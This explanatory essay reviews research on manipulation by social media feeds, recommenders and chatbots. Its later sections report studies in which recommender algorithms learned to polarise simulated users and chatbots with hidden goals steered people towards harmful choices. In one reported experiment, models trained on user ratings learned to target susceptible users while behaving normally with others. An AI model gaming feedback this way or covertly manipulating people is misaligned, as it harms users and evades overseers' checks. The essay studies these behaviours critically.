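Most experiments on dark patterns test one choice on one page. Someone scrolling through a social media feed makes hundreds of small choices in a row about whether to read, reply, swipe or stop, and the software learns from them what to show next. People who say that feeds are manipulative may be making any of these claims:

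- *Unendorsed content:* the feed shows people things they wouldn't choose to see if they thought about it.
- *A changed state:* using the feed makes people angrier, more distracted or more tired.
- *Worse choices:* because of that state, people go on to decide worse, either in the app or after they put the phone down.

One of these claims can be true without the others. A feed full of celebrity gossip may waste an evening without affecting how clearly anyone thinks, and a sad film changes people's mood without making them worse at deciding what to buy. The situational account needs evidence that people choose worse, which is the hardest of the three claims to support.

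### A host who keeps refilling the bowl

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, though the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away. Like this host, the platform in their model tries to make its users happy but can observe only what they do.

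Each user in the model has an impulsive part and a reflective part. Posts arrive one at a time. If a post appeals to the impulsive part, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective part decides. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective part while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing instead of looking at a post.
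- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the reflective part wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a post appeals to the impulsive part, which Kleinberg and his co-authors call "moreishness".

On average, a visit then works out as follows:

posts seen = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts the user wants to see and the second covers those she sees after she has had enough. Suppose *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and the platform makes its posts more and more moreish:

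| *p* | Posts seen per visit | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

If *p* rises any further, a visit does her more harm than good and she stops coming. The platform's engagement figures climb steadily and then suddenly drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

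The platform can't detect the problem from the length of visits. If *p* stayed at 0 and *q* rose to 8/9 because the posts held her interest longer, she would also see nine posts, but her welfare would be 9 instead of 1. Moreish posts aren't always bad for her. If their average value also rose with *p*, for example as 2 + 0.8*p*, her welfare would increase from 5 to a peak of 6 at *p* = 0.5 before falling.

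The model shows how a well-meaning platform could hold people longer than they want to stay. It gives less support to the idea that feeds put people in a bad state. Each moreish post stops the user from considering whether to leave, but only for a moment, and the ninth post is no harder to resist than the first. The user's reflective part also knows this before the visit starts. When *p* is 0.8, she expects to see about four posts too many and opens the app anyway, because the visit still benefits her slightly overall. That is a sensible decision, though she could complain that the platform should have served her better.

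### Steering a feed back

If software learns from behaviour, users might be able to teach it what they really want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how far ahead they would have to think. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. The service favours the singer because those songs keep her listening longer. She can teach it to play calm music instead by refusing the songs, but each time she gives up something she would have enjoyed.

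Suppose a calm song is worth *r*(*b*) to her and one of the singer's songs is worth *r*(*a*). When other listeners' habits push the service strongly towards the singer, refusing is worth the trouble only if she looks further ahead than

*r*(*b*) / (*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))

recommendations. If the two are worth 10 and 5, she has to look more than two recommendations ahead. If they are worth 10 and 9, she has to look more than ten ahead, because each refusal costs nearly as much as she will later gain from a calm song. Someone more short-sighted does best, by her own lights, to take whatever the service plays.

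A "not interested" button makes this easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. The nuisance is useful because people will press the button only if they mean it. If the nuisance is 1 and the singer's songs keep her listening twice as long as calm ones, the threshold falls from ten recommendations to 6.5.

Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and are as far-sighted at the end of a session as at the start. If an hour of scrolling made people more short-sighted, they would become less able to correct the feed the longer they used it. That would be a good example of what the situational account describes, but it is only a conjecture.

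Platforms could also let people say directly what they want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users set how much weight their feed should give to values such as tradition or caring. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants built feeds that reflected the values they chose and were very different from feeds ranked by engagement.

### What people say they want to see

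The best-known test of whether people endorse their feeds is a February 2023 audit of Twitter (now X), reported in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). The researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked for each person, and the researchers used Twitter's API to get the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order.

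The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations. The "other side" means the participant's political opponents.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | |
| Hostility towards the other side | | +0.24 |
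| Reader's opinion of the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The last row supports the claim about unendorsed content, but only for politics. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selections. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. For political tweets, then, people's behavior conflicted with their stated preferences, as Kleinberg's model would predict.

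Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one takes account of whom people follow. Without this comparison, a feed full of angry posts might only show that the user follows angry people. The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline, though, because the ranking also affects it over the years. Users tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranking, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking. A feed that gives people what they ask for might be more pleasant but also more one-sided.

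This drawback may be avoidable. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had already selected half of them. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, hostile content fell a lot and people didn't see more from their own side. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who judges choices by stated preferences, since some people may sincerely want to hear only from those who agree with them.

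People also seem to distinguish between what they enjoy and what they endorse. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) trained one system to predict which news articles people wanted to read and another to predict which they would ideally want to read. The first was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, and the second to recommend personal finance tips. They tested the systems on 6,488 people and compared those for whom the two recommendations differed.

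52% of those offered the article they actually wanted chose to read it, compared with 40% of those offered the "ideal" one. Everyone then had to read their article. Readers enjoyed the "actual" articles more (4.0 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale) but felt less well off for having read them (3.2 against 3.9). People in the "ideal" group were also willing to pay about a fifth more for the service. Some of these differences may come from people giving respectable answers, since few would say they ideally want to read about a paternity scandal. But the study shows that software can learn both what people endorse and what they click on.

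### Values, replies and the feed on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their general values instead of their opinions of particular posts. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X, who reported how much they cared about 19 basic values. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts these users followed. The researchers then checked which values made a post more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed.

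People mostly followed accounts that shared their values (average correlation 0.30), but their values correlated negatively with those the algorithm promoted (−0.15). The algorithm tended to promote posts about tradition, security and following rules, and to demote posts about caring. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

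Participants also thought the algorithm matched their values better than it did. This lends some support to the hidden-influence account, because people who misjudge what a feed promotes can't easily correct for its influence.

Replies may explain part of the mismatch. The posts that people liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well, but those they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). Replies made up only 6.8% of likes, reposts and replies, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If users reply to posts they object to, the algorithm may send them more posts of that kind, which provoke more replies.

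Epstein and colleagues didn't test this loop directly, and their data on individual behaviour came from only 149 people over 24 hours. They also measured whether a post clashed with the values of the person replying, which doesn't show whether the reply was hostile. X may have changed its system since then. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies. He said a recent change to favour replies to friends had cut "ragebait" to roughly a tenth.

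The study is weaker evidence than it may seem that feeds show people content they don't endorse. A woman who cares about kindness might want to know when a politician says something cruel, and she might be proud of her reply. The Twitter audit avoids this problem because participants said whether they wanted to see each tweet. A feed that closely matched people's values would have drawbacks too. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* describes a browser extension that researchers built to re-rank feeds this way, and Epstein warns in the piece that it could echo people's own tastes back to them.

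### When software learns from people in a hurry

A feed can also reflect the state people were in when they produced its training data. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) had 981 people choose films that strangers recommended. The researchers randomly assigned names to the recommendations to suggest the strangers' race and gender. Half the participants had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty. The others had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds.

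People were more likely to choose a film if the name suggested someone like themselves, by 1.4 percentage points when they had plenty of time and by 3.1 points when they were in a hurry. The names had nothing to do with the films, so the larger effect under time pressure looks like a drop in the quality of the choices.

The researchers then trained a recommendation algorithm on each group's choices. The algorithm trained on unhurried choices ranked films recommended by people similar to the participant about one place higher than other films, and the one trained on hurried choices ranked them 2.7 places higher. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant bias in either group's choices, though the algorithms trained on those choices were still biased. So the evidence that hurry makes people more biased comes mainly from the first experiment.

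To see whether something similar happens on Facebook, Agan and colleagues watched 662 American users go through the first 60 items in their News Feed and say how much they wanted to see each friend's post. Facebook ranked posts by friends of the user's own race about 1.2 places higher than posts by other friends that the user wanted to see just as much. In India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims, the gap was 1.1 places.

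The researchers found no such gap in "People You May Know", Facebook's list of suggested friends. This fits the idea that the News Feed picks up its bias from hasty behaviour, since people say they think more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. But the two systems differ in other ways, and the researchers asked users how familiar the suggested friends were rather than how much they wanted to add them, so the two comparisons aren't quite alike.

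Data from a smaller group of 104 users show how the bias might build up. Friends of their own race wrote 45% of the ten posts they most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten posts Facebook showed them, and 60% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on.

These results are evidence of unendorsed content, but they also matter for the situational account. Suppose Ana, who usually scrolls late at night, opens the same app at noon, when she is thinking clearly. Her feed still reflects what she clicked on when she was tired. Nothing has worsened her state at noon, so the account's conditions don't cover her choice, even though her earlier tiredness is affecting it. Agan and colleagues suggest that platforms survey a small sample of users about what they want, find where their answers differ from their clicks, and correct the ranking for everyone.

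### Does scrolling change people's state?

The Twitter audit gives some direct evidence on this, since people said the algorithm's tweets made them feel angrier, sadder and more anxious. But the tweets also made them feel happier, and all the effects except the one on anger were small. Participants rated how they felt after single tweets in a survey, so we don't know what state they would have been in after half an hour of ordinary use.

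*Swiping More, Thinking Less* (Jiang and Ma, 2024) found that watching short videos was associated with less analytic thinking, the kind that lets people correct a mistaken first guess. In an experiment described by San Diego State University (SDSU, 2025), half of 242 students browsed TikTok for five minutes before reading ten news articles online, while the other half went straight to the articles. The students who had browsed TikTok were less focused, and their eyes moved faster across the text. This suggests that a feed can affect how someone approaches the next task, but we can't tell whether five minutes with a magazine would have had the same effect. Skimming an article also isn't necessarily a bad choice.

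Autoplay changes the conditions of choice more directly. When an episode ends on Netflix, the next one starts after five seconds unless the viewer stops it. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) followed 76 regular viewers, half of whom turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. After adjusting for earlier habits, those viewers watched 21 minutes less a day than the others, and their sessions were about 18 minutes shorter. The average gap between episodes grew by 24 seconds. Brennan Schaffner, who led the research, told UChicago that a five-second countdown hardly gives people time to revisit why they opened Netflix.

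That is a large effect for such a small change, given that participants had been watching about 50 minutes a day. Autoplay gives people less time to decide and makes carrying on the easiest option. The effect probably didn't come from a change in how tired or upset they were. Before the experiment, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they watched, which suggests that people may not notice this influence even when they can see the countdown.

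Nobody measured whether the extra 21 minutes were a mistake. In the survey beforehand, 62% of respondents were reluctant to have content play automatically, although all of them had the feature on. But autoplay suits people who use Netflix to fall asleep or as background noise, as several participants did.

Researchers can also study viewers' state by interrupting them. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Seeing Your Mindless Face*, built an app that interrupts short videos with the viewer's live camera image, a selfie, the viewer's name or a black screen. In a laboratory experiment with 84 people, reminders of themselves helped viewers stop voluntarily. The reminders gave no information about the videos, so they seem to have worked by shifting viewers' attention. People most wanted to use the black screen, which was meant as a neutral comparison. Some preferred their faint reflection in it to a clear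 picture of their face.

By contrast, the confirmation box in the dark-pattern experiments hardly helped shoppers who had already decided. People absorbed in videos may not have been deciding anything until something interrupted them.

### Testing whether later choices get worse

The largest experiments on feeds measured political attitudes. Researchers who switched off the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects. But Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues found one on X, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their opinions became more conservative. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), nearly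 5,000 people took part, and switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

This difference may help explain the earlier results. If a feed has already changed someone's opinions, or the accounts they follow, turning it off won't necessarily undo the change. But neither result is much evidence of how well people choose. A move towards conservative opinions isn't a decline in judgment, and people can keep the same opinions while making worse decisions about money or sleep.

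An audit of later choices would need decisions that researchers can mark as right or wrong. Researchers could, for example, add a feed to the transaction test. In the morning, participants would say how much several products were worth to them. That evening, the researchers would randomly assign them to spend half an hour on their usual feed, spend half an hour on the same app in chronological order, or do whatever they would otherwise have done. Everyone would then choose between the same products on the same plain page.

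Comparing the two versions of the feed would show whether the ranking makes people choose worse. The group that spends its evening as usual would provide the baseline that the situational account requires. If most of that group watched television and made just as many mistakes, the feed wouldn't have put anyone in a worse state than their usual evening would have. Researchers should also ask participants again what the products are worth to them, in case the feed has changed what they want rather than how well they choose.

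Such an audit would have to be large. In the first transaction test, unhurried people made errors on the plain page about 38% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 43%, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group, compared with 38 in the autoplay experiment.

Platforms could run a more realistic version with their own advertisements. After users had scrolled for 40 minutes, the platform would show half of them an offer immediately and show the rest the same offer at the start of their next visit. If the first half made more purchases that they later returned or said they regretted, that would suggest that people choose worse late in a session. Clicks alone wouldn't show this. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that algorithms should infer people's mental states instead of only predicting their behaviour, and this kind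 of audit would help show when the two diverge.

Researchers can also test the decision to keep scrolling. The app in *Can't Stop* (2026) prompts people to take a break and records how long they take to stop. Suppose people set themselves a 20-minute limit, and half of them get a ranked feed and half a chronological one. If the ranked-feed group overruns by more, they may be in a worse state, or they may just have better videos to watch. To tell which, the researchers could show everyone the same dull clips once the 20 minutes were up. If the ranked-feed group still took longer to leave, the clips couldn't be the reason, though some people might be staying because they hoped the next one would be better.

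## Can software manipulate without anyone intending it?

Suppose an audit found that a ranked feed makes people worse at deciding when to stop. The engineers could truthfully reply that they never wanted this. The software did what they designed it to do, which was to find clips that people would watch.

Ana's subscription is a simpler case. Suppose the firm lets software set the hours of its cancellation line, and the software tries different hours and keeps those that lead to the fewest cancellations. After a few months, the line opens only from 11 p.m. to 1 a.m. Nobody at the firm chose those hours or knows why they work, but Ana is as tired when she calls as she would be if a manager had planned it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has manipulated her.

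### How much intention manipulation needs

On Noggle's 1996 definition, nobody has manipulated her, because nobody was trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions worse. The definition fits Iago, but it also lets a firm stay innocent of manipulation just by not finding out how its software works.

For Baron, manipulation requires only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that Baron's manipulator needn't be aware of any intention to manipulate. Ana's firm aimed to keep its customers and didn't restrict how the software did so, so on this view the firm probably did manipulate her. That would be harder to say if managers had checked the new hours, asked customers about them, and honestly missed the problem.

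On Klenk's view, manipulators must aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and must disregard whether that method reveals any reasons the person has to do so. They may still care a great deal whether such reasons exist. For example, a parent who tricks a small child into wearing a coat knows that it's cold outside, but doesn't use the cold to persuade the child. Klenk accepts that such tricks are manipulation and suspects that they are often permissible. He used to call this disregard for revealing reasons "carelessness", but explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he now prefers "indifference" because the older word suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan very carefully.

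Late opening hours don't reveal any reason to keep a subscription, and Ana's firm doesn't care whether they do. The firm therefore manipulates her on Klenk's view too. It is less clear whether the software does, because his definition still requires the manipulator to have an aim.

The philosopher Kate Manne argues that people can manipulate others without consciously intending to, and without recognising their motive even when they reflect honestly. In her example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who have paid her too little attention. The presents seem to be a way of making them feel guilty, though Joan would sincerely deny it. We infer her motive from who gets the presents. We might also judge software by the pattern of what it does, even though it has no hidden resentments.

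The philosopher Jessica Pepp and her co-authors drop intention as a requirement for manipulation. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, they discuss a problem for this approach. In one example, someone triggers a sudden desire in a man called Daniel to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. This person has changed Daniel's desires without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him. So either we find a view that covers algorithms and excludes Daniel's case, or we admit that we don't really know what we mean by calling machines manipulative. Pepp and her co-authors are optimistic about finding such a view. It would use "manipulation" in a looser sense than the one that fits Iago, because nobody would need to have a plan.

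It may help to ask whether an influence is accidental instead of whether anyone intended it. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* recommends focusing on non-accidental influence. Whoever upset Daniel did so by accident, but it's no accident that Ana's line opens at 11 p.m., because the software would have picked other hours if more customers had cancelled at night.

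Of these positions, Baron's fits the situational account best. The account's revised fourth condition already covers a steerer who wants a particular decision and doesn't care whether a worse state produces it. Ana's firm wants her to keep paying and never asked how the software got her to do so. The account is also compatible with Manne's point, since it doesn't require the steerer to be conscious of wanting anything. Klenk's indifference is slightly different because it concerns whether people get to see their reasons. A firm could take care over that and still ignore how tired its customers are.

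Baron's position is less useful when nobody wants the particular decision. A company that trains a chatbot to earn good ratings doesn't want anyone to stop taking their medicine, but the chatbot might learn that some users give high ratings to replies that encourage them to stop. To cover this case, the account would have to replace "wants" with something that clearly applies to software. For example, it could require that the software keeps using an influence because of how people respond, and would keep using it even if it worked by making them decide worse. This wording is a reconstruction, like the rest of the account, and applying it requires finding out why the software behaves as it does.

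### Looking for incentives

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation by AI might use, but they don't combine these into a definition of their own.

- *Incentive:* the behaviour increases the reward that the system gets in training.
- *Intent:* we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective.
- *Covertness:* people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
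- *Harm:* on one proposal, people would have been better off if the system hadn't acted as it did.

Ana's phone line shows how software can have an incentive without intent. When the software first tries opening the line at 11 p.m., it is only experimenting. It already has an incentive to keep those hours, since they reduce cancellations, but it hasn't yet acted on that incentive. Once it has the results and returns to 11 p.m. every night, its behaviour follows a pattern that serves its objective. Carroll and colleagues want a notion of intent that captures this difference. They add that attributing intent to a system doesn't excuse the people who designed it.

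Software can also manipulate people without an incentive to do so. Language models learn from novels and websites full of manipulative characters, and may imitate those characters. To find the cause, researchers would have to look at the training data as well as the reward.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, because open influence seems to be either persuasion or coercion, as in the dilemma Klenk describes. But Ana's case, in which she knows the opening hours and hates them, doesn't fit either category well. To judge harm, we have to compare people with how they would have changed without the system, not just with how they were before they used it, or learning something from the news would count as damage. For a feed, the comparison could be with random posts, chronological posts, a competitor's feed or no feed at all.

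Researchers often look for incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects, with boxes for the system's action, its reward, and relevant facts about the world, such as a user's tastes. If a chain of arrows leads from the action through the user's tastes to the reward, the system may have an incentive to change those tastes.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use such diagrams to define *user tampering*. A recommender tampers with users if it learns that changing their preferences, opinions or beliefs now will earn it more reward later. The system doesn't need to observe what it is changing. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender can't tell them apart, but an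 article about national politics will do better with Alice. People's interests affect the reward even though the system sees only clicks, so a search inside the software for a plan to change someone's tastes might find nothing recognisable.

### A feed that changes Leo's tastes

An invented example shows how to test for tampering. Suppose a feed shows Leo ten clips on each of two evenings, and its reward is the number he clicks on. At first, he would click on six out of ten cookery clips but only four out of ten betting clips. An evening of betting clips would give him a taste for betting, and he would click on nine betting clips the next evening.

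| Clips on both evenings | Clicks if the feed can change his tastes | Clicks if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Cookery | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Betting | 4 + 9 = 13 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

Software that counts only tonight's clicks shows Leo cookery, which gets six clicks to betting's four. If it counts both evenings, it shows him betting, which gets 13 clicks in total, compared with 12 for cookery and ten for switching between the two. To test for tampering, we can ask what the software would do if its choices couldn't change Leo. It would show him cookery, so it shows him betting clips only because they change him.

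The example also shows why it matters how far ahead software plans. Carroll and colleagues point out that no recommender can get someone addicted in a single step, but one that plans over many steps might. Platforms have considered optimising for longer-term results, partly to reduce clickbait, but doing so could give their software more opportunities to change people.

Kasirzadeh and Evans found this behaviour in a simulation of political recommendations. A standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, so that later ones matching their new views would succeed more often. Because the simulated users were designed to be polarisable, the study shows that an algorithm can learn this if real people can be polarised in the same way, but not that any platform's algorithm has learned it.

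### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to train software without giving it an incentive to steer people's preferences. They call part of the world *delicate* if it's hard to say what we want it to be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs may be an example. Few people would trust a company to specify which beliefs its users should have, so the method removes the reward for changing users' beliefs instead of trying to reward the right ones.

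Let *r*(*a*, *Z*) be the number of clicks when the feed shows clips *a* to someone with tastes *Z*. Ordinary training scores the two evenings like this:

*r*(*a*₁, *Z*₁) + *r*(*a*₂, *Z*₂)

Here *Z*₂ is Leo's taste on the second evening, which depends on what he saw on the first. A *path-specific objective* replaces *Z*₂ with *Z*\*, the taste he would have had if the feed had done something else by default:

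*r*(*a*₁, *Z*₁) + *r*(*a*₂, *Z*\*)

If the default is an evening of cookery, which leaves Leo's tastes unchanged, then two evenings of betting clips score 4 + 4 = 8. Cookery still scores 12, so the feed shows cookery. If a friend gets Leo into betting, the software can respond to his new taste and show him betting clips, but it gets no credit for creating that taste itself.

The method has a limitation that matters for the situational account. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a simulated agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long route, because it scores the short one as though the person were still there. But if the person falls in by accident,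 this agent takes the short route.

We could similarly train a sales system to treat customers' tiredness as delicate. It would then have no incentive to wear Jonas out, but it might still learn to call him on Friday mornings, when he is already tired from his night shifts. Henrik did this, and the widened account counts it as manipulation too.

Removing an incentive also doesn't stop side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method, path-specific objectives, in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in preferences but didn't stop it, and it didn't make the recommendations meaningfully less accurate. Even a feed that chose articles at random shifted preferences somewhat. A more accurate feed tends to shift them faster, because it shows people the same subjects more often.

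A random feed has no intention or strategy to change people. If a company knows that its feed changes them and doesn't care, the company might still be reckless in Baron's sense. Kasirzadeh and Evans are sceptical of the existing remedies and think that recommenders built on reinforcement learning need a fundamentally different design.

### Chatbots that learned to please

Training chatbots on users' approval creates a similar incentive. Carroll and colleagues suggest this could explain why language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, since a confident tone may win over the people who rate the answers.

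In 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and others tested a stronger version of this worry by training language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulative ways of getting good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving normally with everyone else. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the users were simulated and the models were much weaker than today's. But it showed that models could learn a harmful strategy nobody had asked for, and that checking average behaviour could easily miss it.

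In that experiment, the models found a susceptibility already built into certain users, which is closer to exploiting a weakness than to causing one. The experiment also gives little reason to say that manipulation requires human intent, since the susceptible users would have been no better off if an engineer had planned the strategy.

Some researchers define the problem so that intent doesn't matter. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, count a chatbot's behaviour as a dark pattern "whether intentional or emergent", because outsiders often can't tell which it is. They showed 34 people pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in eleven scenarios. People often took flattery and long-windedness for ordinary chatbot behaviour. Some preferred the manipulative replies because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants variously blamed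 companies and developers, the model, and users. The study examined what people noticed and how they reacted, so it can't show whether the replies led anyone to choose badly.

### Chatbots with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured people's choices in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people three invented problems each, either about money, such as what to buy, or about emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict. Every problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were products that didn't exist, were more than the person needed, or would make the person dependent on them. The harmful responses to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

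People rated the options, discussed the problem with a chatbot, and rated the options again. One group had a neutral chatbot meant to help them. A second group had one with a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option, and a third had one with the same kind of goal plus a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the best one.

| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
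|---|---|---|---|
| Money: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The article's abstract gives slightly different figures for the first row (35.8% for the neutral chatbot and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal), but the gap is large either way.

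By the researchers' standard, the chatbots made people's choices worse, which most dark-pattern experiments can't show. That standard is easy to accept for a product that doesn't exist, but more debatable for venting, which some people may reasonably prefer. The choices were hypothetical, so nobody lost any money. The researchers also excluded people whose health might make them vulnerable to distress, and those people might have been easier to steer.

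It's harder to say how the chatbots did it. Recommending a product that doesn't exist is deceptive, so false content presumably explains some of the results about money. But the chatbot with a list of tactics used invented information in only 3.9% of its replies about money and 1.9% of those about emotional problems. Its most common tactic was making people feel good, which it used in 30% of replies about money and 46% of those about emotional problems. The trickery account would cover this if the good feelings made a bad option seem attractive.

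There is little evidence that the chatbots put people in a state where they choose badly. The chatbot with tactics rarely created urgency (3.0% of its replies about money and 0.3% of its other replies), and Sabour and colleagues don't report whether participants became more tired, hurried or distracted. In the emotional scenarios, people became somewhat more likely to switch to a harmful option as the experiment went on. The researchers suggest that people became less wary of the chatbot's advice. Tiredness could also explain the trend, or it could be chance (*p* = 0.06).

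The researchers gave one of the two manipulative chatbots a goal without telling it how to manipulate anyone, and it did about as much damage as the one with expert tactics. A firm does something similar when it gives its chatbot a sales target and leaves the method open. The firm could truthfully say it never chose to flatter or mislead anyone, which would be an adequate defence under Noggle's 1996 definition but not under Baron's or Klenk's.

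### Telling people about the goal

If hidden goals are so effective, revealing them should help. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment in which 488 people in the United States asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they felt unsure about. The chatbot secretly pushed them towards something harmful, such as taking high risks with their money. After its third reply, about half of them saw a warning that the chatbot might be manipulative, and could from then on look up which tactic each reply used and what goal it might serve.

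People without the warnings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's view on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for those with the warnings. In the first dark-pattern experiment by Bogliacino and colleagues, disclosure hardly helped unhurried people, but it came after they had chosen. With the chatbot, people learned about the influence while they were still making up their minds.

The result supports the hidden-influence account, since revealing the chatbot's methods and goals removed most of its effect. But the warnings also gave people a good reason to distrust the advice. Anyone would discount a financial tip after learning that the adviser was trying to get them to gamble. The experiment measured beliefs and intentions instead of choices, and it wasn't designed to show whether the conversation had impaired anyone's judgment. People in both groups became about 11 points more confident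 in their beliefs.

The warnings drew on unusually good information, because the interface had access to the chatbot's plan for each reply. The tactics were hard to identify without that plan. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs.

The experiment also illustrates one of Klenk's objections to the hidden-influence account. Both groups talked to the same chatbot, with the same instructions. By Susser and colleagues' definition, it manipulated the people who didn't notice what it was doing, but only attempted to manipulate those who did. Klenk thinks that whether an act is manipulative should depend on what the manipulator does, not on whether the target sees through it. He also worries that if exposing manipulation makes it disappear, governments may prefer to educate the public because that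 is easier than restraining the manipulators.

### Authority, urgency and setting

Some experiments change how a chatbot words its advice and keep the content roughly the same. In Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, 120 people each completed twelve tasks in which they could accept or reject a chatbot's suggestion. Some suggestions appealed to expert authority, some to urgency or fear, some to what most people do, and some to the good of others. The researchers combined compliance, trust and emotional reaction into a single score between 0 and 1:

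| Wording | Average score |
|---|---|
| Authority | 0.58 |
| Urgency or fear | 0.53 |
| What most people do | 0.49 |
| The good of others | 0.46 |
| Neutral | 0.22 |

More intense versions of each appeal scored higher. For authority, the score rose from 0.41 at the lowest intensity to 0.74 at the highest.

These differences are large, but the combined score makes them hard to interpret. Someone who became upset could score higher without following the advice any more often. Asif and colleagues report that compliance changed significantly, but they don't give compliance rates for each wording. They also don't say whether the suggestions were good, so people who followed them weren't necessarily choosing worse. An appeal to authority may even improve choices if the authority is real.

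The urgency condition could have been a useful test of the situational account, because hurry is part of the state in which a person decides. The researchers recorded how long people took to respond, which might have shown whether urgent wording rushed them, but the score doesn't include response times. For now, the experiment mainly shows that wording changed how people responded.

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, studied the chatbots instead of the people, running six language models through 13,590 simulated scenarios, including sales, debates and committee decisions. Following Akbulut and colleagues (2026), they define manipulation as distorting, withholding or structuring information in ways that undermine informed decisions. Because this definition is about information, it wouldn't clearly cover a phone line that opens only at midnight.

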